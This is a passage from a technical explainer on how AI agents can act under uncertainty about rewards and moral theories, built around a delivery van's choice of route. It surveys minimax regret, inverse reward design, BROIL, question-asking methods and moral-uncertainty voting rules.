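where P(wᵢ) is the credence in candidate i and μ is the list of feature totals that π produces. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the agent can average the candidate weights first and then plan as if the average were the true weight. The average privacy weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, so the courtyard costs 2 × 2.9 = 5.8. The courtyard remains the better choice as long as the credence in a weight of 20 is below about 21 per cent.

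Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, object that this throws away the information about uncertainty that the learner worked to obtain. The agent treats this driver like one whose privacy weight is known to be 2.9. A defender can reply that, if the credences are accurate, no other rule does better on average. For 100 drivers with independent weights, the total penalty would be about 580 for the courtyard and 1,000 for the street. But this argument is weaker for 100 trips with one driver, because the unknown weight is the same on every trip. The penalties don't average out, so the courtyard's total will be either 200 or 4,000.

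Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, tested the rule on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The learner received five comparisons between demonstrations, none of which entered one region of the table. The weight on entering that region could therefore be anything from −1 to 1, but the average of the sampled rewards was positive. An arm that planned with this average spent 13.5 of 200 steps in the region and 94.5 at the target. An arm that used a more cautious rule, explained below, spent only 1.7 steps in the region and about as long at the target (102.0 steps).

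The gap is less decisive than it looks because the number of steps in the region varied widely between episodes. The test also counts every step there against the agent, although the demonstrations gave no information about the region. If the region had been good, the cautious arm would have made the mistake.

### The worst case and its reference point

A much more cautious agent chooses the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable candidate:

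maximise, over policies π: the smallest value of wᵢ · μ among the candidates

The courtyard's worst reward is −40 and the street's is −10, so this agent takes the street. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) warn in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that considering only unlikely disasters can produce absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

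Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a less obvious flaw. The result depends on where we set zero. If we measure both routes relative to the street, the street is always worth 0 and the courtyard is worth 8 or −30, so the street has the better worst case. If we measure them relative to the courtyard, the courtyard is always worth 0 and the street is worth −8 or 30, so the courtyard has the better worst case, even though the routes and weights haven't changed.

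Expected reward doesn't have this problem, because moving the zero point adds the same amount to the expected reward of every route. The worst-case rule compares rewards under different candidates, so moving the zero point can change which route is chosen if it adds more under one candidate than under another. The right zero point can't be inferred from behaviour, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour.

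### Minimax regret

One solution is to compare each route with the best route under the same candidate weight. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise, over policies π: the largest value, among candidates i, of (best possible wᵢ · μ′) − (wᵢ · μ)

where μ′ stands for the feature totals of a rival policy. Lazzati and Metelli use the same idea to choose between rewards that fit a person's behaviour equally well. Any constant added under one candidate now appears in both terms and cancels. The courtyard's largest regret is 40 − 10 = 30 and the street's is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent takes the street wherever we put zero.

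Minimax regret is often less cautious than the worst-case rule. Suppose the street runs past ground-floor windows and so causes 1.4 units of intrusion. Its penalty is then 11.4 in the likely case and 38 in the unlikely one, while the courtyard's is still 2 and 40. The worst-case rule picks the street, which is 2 better in the unlikely case but 9.4 worse in the likely one. Minimax regret picks the courtyard because its largest regret is 2, compared with 9.4 for the street.

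With long tasks, an agent can't list every policy and every possible reward. One standard solution, called constraint generation, is to build up a short list of threats:

1. The agent finds the policy with the smallest regret against the threats listed so far. Each threat is a candidate reward together with a rival policy.
2. It searches for the reward and rival that would make this policy look worst.
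3. If they produce more regret than any threat on the list, it adds them and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops.

In the courtyard example, the agent first proposes the courtyard and finds a regret of 30 if the weight is 20. It then proposes the street and finds a regret of 8 if the weight is 1. With both weights on its list, the search ends with the street, which has the smaller maximum regret. If the agent may randomise, it can do slightly better by crossing the courtyard 21 per cent of the time, which reduces the maximum expected regret to 6.3.

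The second step takes the most computation. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, speed it up by considering only policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward. There are often still too many of these, so in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* they use an approximate set, adding and removing policies as they learn more about the reward.

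A more basic objection is that minimax regret ignores probabilities. It would choose the street even if the privacy weight had only a one-in-a-million chance of being 20. The choice can also depend on the limits the designer sets, as with Lazzati and Metelli's method. If the privacy weight could range from 1 to some limit, the agent would cross the courtyard only if that limit were below 9.

The rule is easier to defend when nobody can give credible probabilities, and when the agent can ask questions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) combines minimax regret with questions to the user. The goal is for the user to specify the reward only as precisely as an optimal or near-optimal policy requires. In the courtyard example, the agent only needs to ask whether the privacy weight is above or below 5. It would then know which route is better, so its regret would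 fall to zero even though the exact weight would still be unknown. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) extended the approach to rewards that are sums of separate parts, like the driver's.

### Caution where nobody tested the reward

A hand-written reward can leave weights open too. Suppose the firm gives the van a reward that subtracts 10 for each unit of risk and nothing for intrusion, after testing it only on public roads. The zero may mean that the firm doesn't care about intrusion, or that nobody thought about courtyards.

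Like Ratner and colleagues' later method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *inverse reward design* treats a stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the stated reward tends to work well in the environments the designer had in mind, but not necessarily elsewhere. The credence in a candidate w is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w · μ̃) ÷ Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior credence, μ̃ is the list of feature totals that the stated reward produces in the test environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written.

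On the firm's test roads, every possible stated reward produces zero intrusion. The privacy weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w), and affects neither. As a result, the firm's stated weight of zero on privacy leaves the agent's credences about privacy unchanged. The test roads did involve risk to pedestrians, so the stated weight on risk is informative.

Calculating Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a sample of those rewards, or approximate the whole calculation with ordinary IRL. In the second method, the agent works out what the stated reward would make it do in the test environment, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by the designer.

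Their agent acts by sampling candidate weights and applying the worst-case rule, so it needs a reference point. They compared three and got the best results by assigning zero reward to the average feature totals from the test environment. For the van, this means judging new routes against a typical trip on public roads. They also compared using the worst candidate for the whole trip with using the worst one for each step. Choosing per step is more pessimistic, since there may be no single candidate that rates every step that badly, but it worked better. A sampled candidate then only has to penalize one kind of dangerous terrain, rather than every kind at once.

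"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated robot crossing a grid. The designer's environment was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the stated reward encouraged reaching a target and discouraged walking on grass. The new environment was also 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten. In the hardest version, the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. A robot that took the stated reward literally often walked into the lava, and one using inverse reward design did so less often. The improvement was smaller when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before any planning began.

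The method also helped when the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in the designer's environment. In the new environment, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The stated reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in the designer's environment, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

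The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights, and by that standard the gold is as bad as the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the solution will be to ask the designer. That seems right to me for the firm's van, since one question about courtyards would settle how to treat all of them.

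### Mixing the average with the worst cases

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, lets the user choose a point between the average and the worst case. The agent maximises

λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst 1 − α share of cases)

The second average is called *conditional value at risk*. The parameter α sets what fraction of cases, starting from the worst, it covers, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the overall average counts. When λ is 1, this is the expected-reward rule.

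In the courtyard example, the worst 20 per cent of cases for the courtyard are the 10 per cent in which it costs 40 and another 10 per cent in which it costs 2, so its average cost across them is 21. The street costs 10 in every case.

| Share of cases in the tail | Courtyard's average cost in the tail | The agent crosses the courtyard if |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 40 | λ is above 0.88 |
| Worst 20% | 21 | λ is above 0.72 |
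| Worst 50% | 9.6 | λ has any value |

A simpler measure, *value at risk*, uses only the reward at one percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a rule of this kind, at the first percentile, to score chatbot replies cautiously. The measure does not account for how bad the cases beyond that percentile are. At the 15th percentile, for example, the courtyard's loss is 2 whether the high privacy weight is 20 or 2,000.

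BROIL starts with a sample of rewards from Bayesian IRL. It then solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, for how often the agent should take each action in each state. Once the sample was ready, solving the program took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 squares.

Brown and colleagues tested it on a factory's decision about when to replace machine parts. Replacement is expensive, while leaving an ageing machine alone is usually cheap but occasionally very costly. They used 2,000 sampled rewards and a tail of 1 per cent. The agent never replaced anything with λ at 1, but with λ at 0 it sometimes replaced parts in the two middle stages of ageing and always did in the last. Values in between reduced expected reward a little and improved the tail a lot.

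The reference point also matters here. In another test, the demonstrator avoided red squares, but the demonstration didn't show how bad they were. When the agent considered only the tail of its own reward, it took a shortcut through one red square, because the longer path over white squares might also have a low reward. When it measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red squares completely.

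Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to continuous movement. In one test, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, and it learned from only three comparisons between demonstrations. With λ at 0.8, it collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 of 100 steps in the border. A robot that used the average reward collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. The average reward gave about as much weight to standing in the safe area as to collecting rubbish, so the robot gained little by collecting it. But 0.8 was the best of the values they tried, and a user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ by comparing results.

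Someone therefore has to justify λ and α on other grounds. Brown and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the job, since a vacuum cleaner's mistake about a carpet does less harm than a car's mistake about an object on the road. They also warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, because it protects only against uncertainty the agent has represented.

### What an answer is worth

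The agent may be able to ask the driver about privacy before choosing. If the weight turns out to be 1, it will cross the courtyard at a cost of 2, and if it is 20, it will take the street at a cost of 10. The expected cost after asking is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, compared with 5.8 without asking. The answer is therefore worth up to 3.0:

value of asking = expected reward of the best choice after the answer − expected reward of the best choice now

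If asking delays the van, an agent carrying groceries should ask if the delay is under three minutes, because each minute is worth 1. With medicine, each minute is worth 5, so it should ask only if the delay is under 36 seconds. The answer also applies to later trips and would be worth 300 over 100 such trips, so it makes sense to ask early. An agent that minimises its largest regret would accept a larger loss to ask on a single trip, up to 8, because that is its largest regret if it doesn't ask.

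An unreliable answer is worth less. If the driver reports the right weight 90 per cent of the time, the expected cost after asking is 3.82, so the answer is worth 1.98. At 70 per cent, the answer is worth nothing, because even if the driver reported a weight of 20, the agent's credence in it would rise only to about 21 per cent, and the courtyard would still have a slightly lower expected cost than the street.

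Handing the choice back to the driver works in a similar way. If the driver picks the right route with probability q, whatever the true weight is, the expected loss is 13 − 10.2q, which is lower than 5.8 when q is above about 0.71. Handing back the choice is better than asking for the weight if the driver finds it much easier to choose between two visible routes than to put a number on privacy. It is worse if the driver is distracted or has so little time to decide that taking over is dangerous.

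### Asking about conflicting norms

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations with questions. It is meant for cases where experts follow different norms and someone has to decide how much each norm should count. In the first of its two stages, the learner uses adversarial IRL to learn a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations. It then divides each reward by the total that an imitator of that expert earns, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are large. The designer can also add a reward for the main task.

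The second stage learns the weights on these rewards:

1. The learner starts with equal credence in all non-negative weights up to a certain size.
2. It trains the agent for a while on the average of the weights, which is the expected-reward rule again.
3. From pairs of the agent's own recent trajectories, it chooses one to show to a person, who says which is better.
4. It updates its credences using the exponential choice model, then returns to the second step.

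To choose a pair of trajectories, the learner calculates how much of its current credence each answer is expected to remove, and scores the pair by the smaller amount. This favours questions that are useful whatever the person says. However, two identical trajectories get the highest possible score, even though the answer would reveal nothing. A measure based on the value of the answer would give that pair a score of zero.

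In the emergency task, six people are lost on a grid of 36 squares, and the agent has 75 steps to lead them out. Its main reward is for time spent at a fire extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues learned a second reward from 50 demonstrations of saving people, then answered the agent's questions by always ranking lives saved first and using time at the extinguisher to break ties.

| Method | Questions | People saved (of 6) | Fire-extinguishing score |
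|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Reward learned only from comparisons | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

After 10 questions, MORAL's agent already saved everyone consistently, but it spent less time on the fire. The comparison shows how much a method can gain from having the right components in advance, since the other method had neither the demonstrations nor the main reward and had to learn everything from the person's answers.

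The delivery task takes place on a larger grid, with 12 packages to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. The agent has only 50 steps, which isn't enough to do everything. One set of demonstrations favoured helping and the other favoured cleaning, while both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues ran the method with many target ratios of delivering, helping and cleaning, using 25 questions each time. Most of the agents came close to their targets. Agents that gave more weight to deliveries also broke more vases, because the delivery reward ignored vases.

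In a further test without the delivery reward, simulated answers always favoured the trajectory that broke more vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer. Both experts' rewards penalised broken vases, so no non-negative combination of the two could reward breaking them. This protection is lost if even one candidate reward permits the harm, as the delivery reward does.

The method also tolerated random mistakes in the answers fairly well. When 30 per cent of the answers were random, well-chosen questions still gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. But all the answers came from programs with fixed preferences, and people may be inconsistent in ways that are harder to handle. MORAL also relies on one person's answers to find the compromise between the experts that this person prefers, which doesn't establish that this person should decide.

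### When the true weight is not among the candidates

All these methods can fail if the agent's starting assumptions exclude the true weight. Suppose the agent considers only privacy weights between 1 and 4, but the true weight is 20. The courtyard is the better route for any weight below 5, so it has the lowest expected cost, the best worst case, no regret and the best tail. Every rule chooses it, and the driver loses 30 on each trip.

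Asking doesn't help, because the agent calculates that no answer could change its route and assigns the question no value. The same happens if privacy is missing from its list of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design can't be expected to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Even a prior that includes the true reward can do harm if it gives it too little credence. At a credence of 0.001 in a weight of 20, the value of asking falls to 0.03, equivalent to less than two seconds of delay with groceries.

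A wider range of candidate rewards is less likely to leave out the true one, but it also makes the cautious rules more conservative. An agent that minimises its largest regret will avoid the courtyard forever if the range extends above 9, even if the driver doesn't mind crossing it.

The firm could also have the driver take over on a few trips chosen at random, so that the decision would not depend on the agent's own credences. If the driver then used the street, no weight between 1 and 4 would explain the choice well, and the firm would have a reason to check the agent's assumptions. This would take a little of the driver's time on each of those trips.

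## Moral uncertainty methods for values without a common scale

Crossing the courtyard has a reward 8 higher than taking the street if a unit of intrusion has a weight of 1, and 30 lower if the weight is 20. To compare the 8 with the 30, an agent needs both numbers in the same unit. A perfect chooser's behaviour can't provide that common unit, because its choices stay the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number.

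That does little harm if both weights are guesses about one driver and the agent measures them against the same minutes, but it matters much more if they come from rival moral views. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 in a relaxed view that treats intrusion as a small nuisance, with a weight of 1. It has a credence of 0.1 in a strict view that treats intrusion as a serious wrong, with a weight of 20. Let one unit on the strict view equal k units on the relaxed view. Weighted by credence, the courtyard's advantage on the relaxed view is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the street's advantage on the strict view is 0.1 × 30k = 3k. The agent should therefore cross the courtyard if k is 1, but take the street if k is above 2.4.

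Someone certain of the strict view would behave the same way for any value of k, so we can't infer k from their demonstrations. Philosophers call this the problem of *intertheoretic comparison*, which means comparing how much is at stake according to different moral theories.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use *choiceworthiness* for the strength of the reasons to choose an option according to one theory. When theories share a unit, they recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

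expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over theories i of Cᵢ × CWᵢ(option)

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ is the choiceworthiness it assigns. This is the expected-reward rule with moral theories in place of candidate rewards.

Their main argument is that moral doubt should work like any other doubt. Even if moral truths couldn't have been otherwise, it can still make sense to give them probabilities, as it does for the digits of π. If you haven't worked out the thousandth digit, a bet that pays a dollar if it's a 7 is worth about 10 cents to you. They also imagine Sophie, who doesn't know whether chickens count as persons, and can't tell if her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences matter morally. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

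The rule also allows hedging. In another of their cases, Susan is evenly divided over whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems sensible, but a rule that always follows one theory can't select it, because neither theory ranks it best.

A common objection is that the rule demands too much. Peter Singer argues that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. If giving is at least permissible on every theory, the rule seems to require it even of someone with a tiny credence in Singer's view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that neglecting oneself and one's family is a slight mistake on some theories, so the size of the credence matters. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. Most people would probably agree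 that one should spend that much for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but they would be less sure at one in a hundred. By this rough estimate, a 10 per cent credence in Singer's view is enough to require giving, and a credence below 1 per cent may not be. This reply relies on comparing the stakes of different theories.

### Whether moral theories share a unit

Even similar theories can be hard to compare. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse off. MacAskill and colleagues show that saving one person doesn't provide a common unit for the two theories, even though both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a life-saving drug gives people nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug adds 9 on the utilitarian scale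 and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one. For a 64-year-old, it adds 9 and about 0.54. If we treat the drug's benefit as the same size on both scales, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units for the 16-year-old and about 16.5 for the 64-year-old.

Even when there is an obvious unit for comparing two theories, using it can let one theory decide the choice when the agent thinks that theory is very unlikely. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers raising the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness from 1 to 0.5. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the gain in the total is 6 billion and the loss in the average is 0.5. An agent would then have to support the change unless it was more than 99.99999999 per cent sure that only the average matters.

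But some comparisons seem easy, especially between views that differ on a single issue. For example, killing animals is much worse if they have rights than if they don't, and we can see this without a theory of units. The relaxed and strict views look like another such case. Both give pedestrian risk a weight of 10 and they disagree only about privacy, which suggests that k is 1.

That comparison holds the weight on risk fixed, but we could hold the weight on intrusion fixed instead. On the strict view, a unit of intrusion matters twice as much as a unit of risk. Weights of 10 for risk and 20 for intrusion express this (k = 1), but so do 0.5 and 1 (k = 0.05) or 25 and 50 (k = 2.5). The right choice depends on why someone would hold the strict view. If they think the relaxed view is right about pedestrians and wrong about residents, k is 1. If they think it underestimates what we owe to other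 people generally, k could be 2.5, and the agent should take the street.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the same point with a woman who used to value her family's welfare above that of strangers and now values everyone's equally. She may have decided that family ties add no value to a person's welfare, or that she should treat everyone as family. Both conclusions rank her options identically, but more is at stake if the second is right. They call the second an *amplified* version of the first and treat the two as separate theories, so a person can divide their credence between them.

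Dividing credence this way can give different answers depending on which view's unit we fix. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 5. If we fix the relaxed view's unit, the average k is 3, so the street wins by 9 to 7.2. If we fix the strict view's unit, the relaxed view's unit is worth either 1 or 0.2, which averages 0.6, and the courtyard wins by 4.32 to 3. Averaging gives a definite answer only if some unit stays fixed across all the views. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such a unit exists, because degrees of choiceworthiness are real quantities about which theories can conflict. Even if they are right, the agent still needs some way to measure those quantities.

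### Following the most credible theory

My Favourite Theory avoids the problem by not comparing values across theories. Gustafsson describes it as following the theory in which you have most credence. The agent would cross the courtyard because 0.9 is more than 0.1, whatever k is. In 2014, Gustafsson and Olle Torpman refined the rule to handle ties and theories that permit several options. For example, if the favourite theory permits both routes, the agent uses the next most credible theory to choose between them.

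The rule's answer depends on how we count theories. Suppose we split the relaxed view into ten slightly different ones, with weights on intrusion between 0.9 and 1.1 and a credence of 0.09 in each. The strict view, with a credence of 0.1, is now the favourite, so the agent takes the street, although its credence that the courtyard is better is still 0.9.

Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two theories as one if you are certain never to face a situation where they conflict. That doesn't merge the ten views, since weights of 0.9 and 1.1 will give different answers for some courtyard. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this way of counting would leave real people with only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. In their example, someone has a credence of 2 per cent in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. Under the rule, she must act as a utilitarian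 even when all 98 versions imply that this is wrong.

Gustafsson has also suggested grouping theories that share a unit, choosing the group with the most credence, and maximising expected choiceworthiness within it. This works for the ten relaxed views, but it doesn't work if the 98 versions of prioritarianism have no common unit.

Another rule, My Favourite Option, chooses the option most likely to be permissible. Its choice doesn't depend on how the theories are divided, and the agent crosses the courtyard. But it still ignores the stakes. With credences of 51 and 49 per cent in two theories, it would accept a grave wrong on the less likely theory to avoid a slight wrong on the more likely one.

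### Giving theories an equal say

An agent can put two theories' numbers on similar scales even if the theories have no common unit. Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling every theory so that the distance from the worst option to the best is the same. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that put nearly every option at one extreme or the other. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 1 per cent in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. If both scales have the same length, one lie counts as much as those 10 billion lives. Sophie then wouldn't be allowed to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the ban were one in a hundred million.

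*Variance voting*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt developed with MacAskill and Ord, equalises the typical spread instead of the full range. For each theory, the agent calculates

normalised score = (choiceworthiness − the theory's mean) ÷ the theory's standard deviation

and then takes the average of the scores, weighted by credence. Any change of unit cancels out, so k no longer matters.

Two mathematical arguments support using the standard deviation. The first is that a theory has no influence on a decision if it gives every option the same score, so we can measure its influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation. The second is that theories have equal influence if a small increase in the credence of any one of them improves the expected result by the same amount, measured in that theory's normalised scores.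 Cotton-Barratt proved that only variance normalisation meets this condition.

The result depends heavily on which options the calculation includes. Suppose the van makes a second trip on a day when roadworks keep most people off the street, so the street adds only 0.3 units of risk.

| View | Busy street: courtyard | Busy street: street | Quiet street: courtyard | Quiet street: street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
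| Relaxed | −2 | −10 | −2 | −3 |
| Strict | −40 | −10 | −40 | −3 |

If the agent normalises each trip separately, the better route on each view scores +1 and the worse route scores −1, however far apart their original scores were. The courtyard gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on both trips. With only two options, the method always picks the better route on the view with more credence, just as My Favourite Theory does.

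If the agent instead uses each view's average variance across the two trips, the standard deviations are about 2.9 for the relaxed view and 16.8 for the strict one. The agent then takes the quiet street once its credence in the strict view passes 14 per cent, but takes the busy street only above 61 per cent. This is more reasonable, since on the relaxed view the route hardly matters when the street is quiet.

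MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise within a single decision, partly because nobody could work out the spread of a theory's scores over every conceivable option. One worry is that this loses information about how much is at stake in each decision. They reply that if two theories have no common unit, it makes no sense to say that a decision matters more on one than on the other. That doesn't fully answer the worry, because stakes can also be compared within one theory. On the relaxed view alone, the choice of route matters eight times as much when the street is busy, and normalising each decision separately discards this information.

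The method also needs a way to count options. In one of their examples, two theories have the same variance of 54 across four options. Splitting one option into two morally identical ones changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so one theory loses influence for no good reason. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two halves together count as much as the original. For theories that only rank options, they replace choiceworthiness with the Borda count, a voting rule that also appears in reward models trained on people's comparisons.

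### Bargains and lotteries

Another approach is to imagine representatives of the theories negotiating over several decisions at once. Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have explored this with the *Nash bargaining solution*, which chooses the agreement with the largest product of gains:

(gain on the relaxed view)^0.9 × (gain on the strict view)^0.1

The gains measure how much better the agreement is than the *disagreement point*, the outcome if talks fail. Multiplying the strict view's units by k multiplies the product by k^0.1 for every agreement, so the best agreement stays the same.

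Suppose that failing to agree leaves each view with its lowest score on both trips. The best agreement without randomising is to cross the courtyard when the street is busy and take the street when it is quiet. This gains 8 on the relaxed view and 37 on the strict one, for a credence-weighted product of about 9.3. Swapping the two routes gives a product of only 1.4, and taking the same route both times gives zero because one view gains nothing. The strict view has a credence of only 0.1, but the agreement follows it on the trip where doing so lowers the relaxed view's score by only 1.

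The weakness of bargaining is that its result depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed if talks fail. If the agent may randomise, the best agreement is to cross the courtyard on 10 per cent of quiet days and every busy day. But if failed talks would lead to a lottery in which the relaxed view has a 90 per cent chance of deciding both trips, the agent should cross on about 75 per cent of quiet days. It is hard to say which disagreement point is right, because no talks take place and there is no actual failure to base it on.

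The *moral parliament* is a looser version of the same idea. Delegates hold seats in proportion to the credence in their theories and can make deals before they vote. In Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's version, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives small parties something to trade, which they wouldn't have if the majority always won.

Actually holding such a lottery could be dangerous. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a button that shuts down the internet forever. Only one theory, with a credence of 0.1 per cent, recommends pressing it. An agent that drew lots 1,000 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of pressing it at least once. In Nick Bostrom's earlier proposal, the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. This avoids the danger, though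 the deals then depend on the delegates being wrong about the rules.

### Fanaticism

A rule is *fanatical* if a theory with very little credence can determine its choice by assigning enormous stakes. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate this with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the room on the right. The room on the left is behind a closed door and has a 50 per cent chance of containing four residents, so going left would save two people on average. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that favours the left room and 0.01 in a theory on which abandoning a person in plain danger is an extreme wrong.

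| Room | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because the duty-based theory accounts for nearly all of both totals. If most of the people the robot serves hold utilitarian views, they are unlikely to trust it.

Infinite stakes cause a worse problem. If lying is infinitely wrong under one theory, any credence above zero in that theory seems to rule out a lie that would save ten lives. But the agent should also have some credence in a theory under which letting those people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an undefined expected value, so the rule gives no answer.

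MacAskill and colleagues reply that ordinary decision theory has the same problem, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven for those who go to church. They expect any solution there to work for moral theories too. Their reply shows that the problem isn't unique to moral uncertainty, but it doesn't help an agent that has to act now. They also suggest treating an absolute ban as a ranking with no amounts attached. The Borda count then applies, and the ban can't swamp the other theories.

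The agent can also keep the common scale and change how it averages. Szabo and colleagues propose dropping the most extreme evaluations before taking the mean, or using the median, weighted by credence. The robot's median scores are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so it goes left. They prove that the median is never fanatical and that expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be.

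The median goes too far in the other direction. An agent using it with a credence of 0.49 in the strict view would still cross the courtyard, even if that view put the loss at 30 million instead of 30. Szabo and colleagues' rules also require theories to share a scale, so they don't help when k is unknown. Variance voting needs no common scale and would also send the robot left, but only because, in a single choice between two options, it ignores the stakes.

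### Teaching an agent to vote

Moral philosophers usually discuss one decision at a time. A robot makes many small ones, and an early action may only make sense because of what it allows later. Ecoffet and Lehman adapted two voting methods to this setting. In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory, and voting works as follows:

1. Each program receives the same budget of votes for the whole task.
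2. At every step, it votes for or against each available action, with votes of any size.
3. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
4. Each program's budget falls by the size of its votes. If it tries to overspend, the agent scales its votes down to what is left.

Each program is trained against the others to get the best total for its own theory. It can therefore vote tactically, for instance by putting all its votes on an action that is only slightly better than the alternative.

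The other method is variance voting for sequences of actions. The agent learns an action value Qᵢ(s,a) for each theory i and chooses the action with the highest value of

sum over i of Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s)) ÷ σᵢ

where μᵢ(s) is the average action value in state s and σᵢ² is the variance between actions, averaged over all the states the agent encounters. Ecoffet and Lehman show that, under some simplifying assumptions, this is what Nash voting becomes if votes have to reflect the theories' real values.

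They tested both methods on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people (from 1 to 10) unless the agent intervenes. One theory is utilitarian and counts everyone harmed. The other is deontological, which here means it counts only harm the agent causes.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −X | 0 | All versions |
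| Divert the trolley towards one person | −1 | −1 | Classic and doomsday versions |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | Double version |
| Push a large man in front of it | −1 | −4 | Double version |
| Trigger "doomsday" | −300 | −10 | Doomsday version |

In the classic version, as in the courtyard, the result of maximising expected choiceworthiness depends on the units used. At equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if X is above 2. Changing the deontological score for diverting from −1 to −10 expresses the same theory in a smaller unit, but the agent then does not divert the trolley for any X up to 10. Variance voting gives the same result in either unit.

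Nash voting had a different problem, which was that it ignored the stakes when there was only one decision. The theory with more credence won whether there were two people on the track or ten, because both programs used their whole vote budget on that decision. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget, the first decision depended somewhat on the stakes, since saving votes for the second could be useful.

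Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even in a single trolley problem, because the agent normalised over many episodes with different values of X, the number of people in the trolley's path. If we treat the classic version as one choice, with X equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the agent needs a credence of about 84 per cent in utilitarianism to divert the trolley when X is 2, but only about 37 per cent when X is 10. If it normalised separately for each value of X, the threshold would be 50 per cent in both cases.

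The double version tests whether a method can compromise. Diverting the trolley towards two people is fairly good on both theories when X is large, though best on neither. Under Nash voting, the agent always pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor glitches. It sometimes compromised when each program trained without knowing which theory it was up against. Variance voting readily chose the compromise. In the one-choice calculation with ten people on the track, the compromise wins at any credence in utilitarianism between about 14 and 80 per cent.

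The doomsday version shows a flaw in variance voting that Nash voting doesn't have. Both theories rank doomsday last by a wide margin, so adding it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two actions. But it increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, which weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else. In the one-choice calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed for variance voting to choose saving ten people rises from 37 to 78 per cent.

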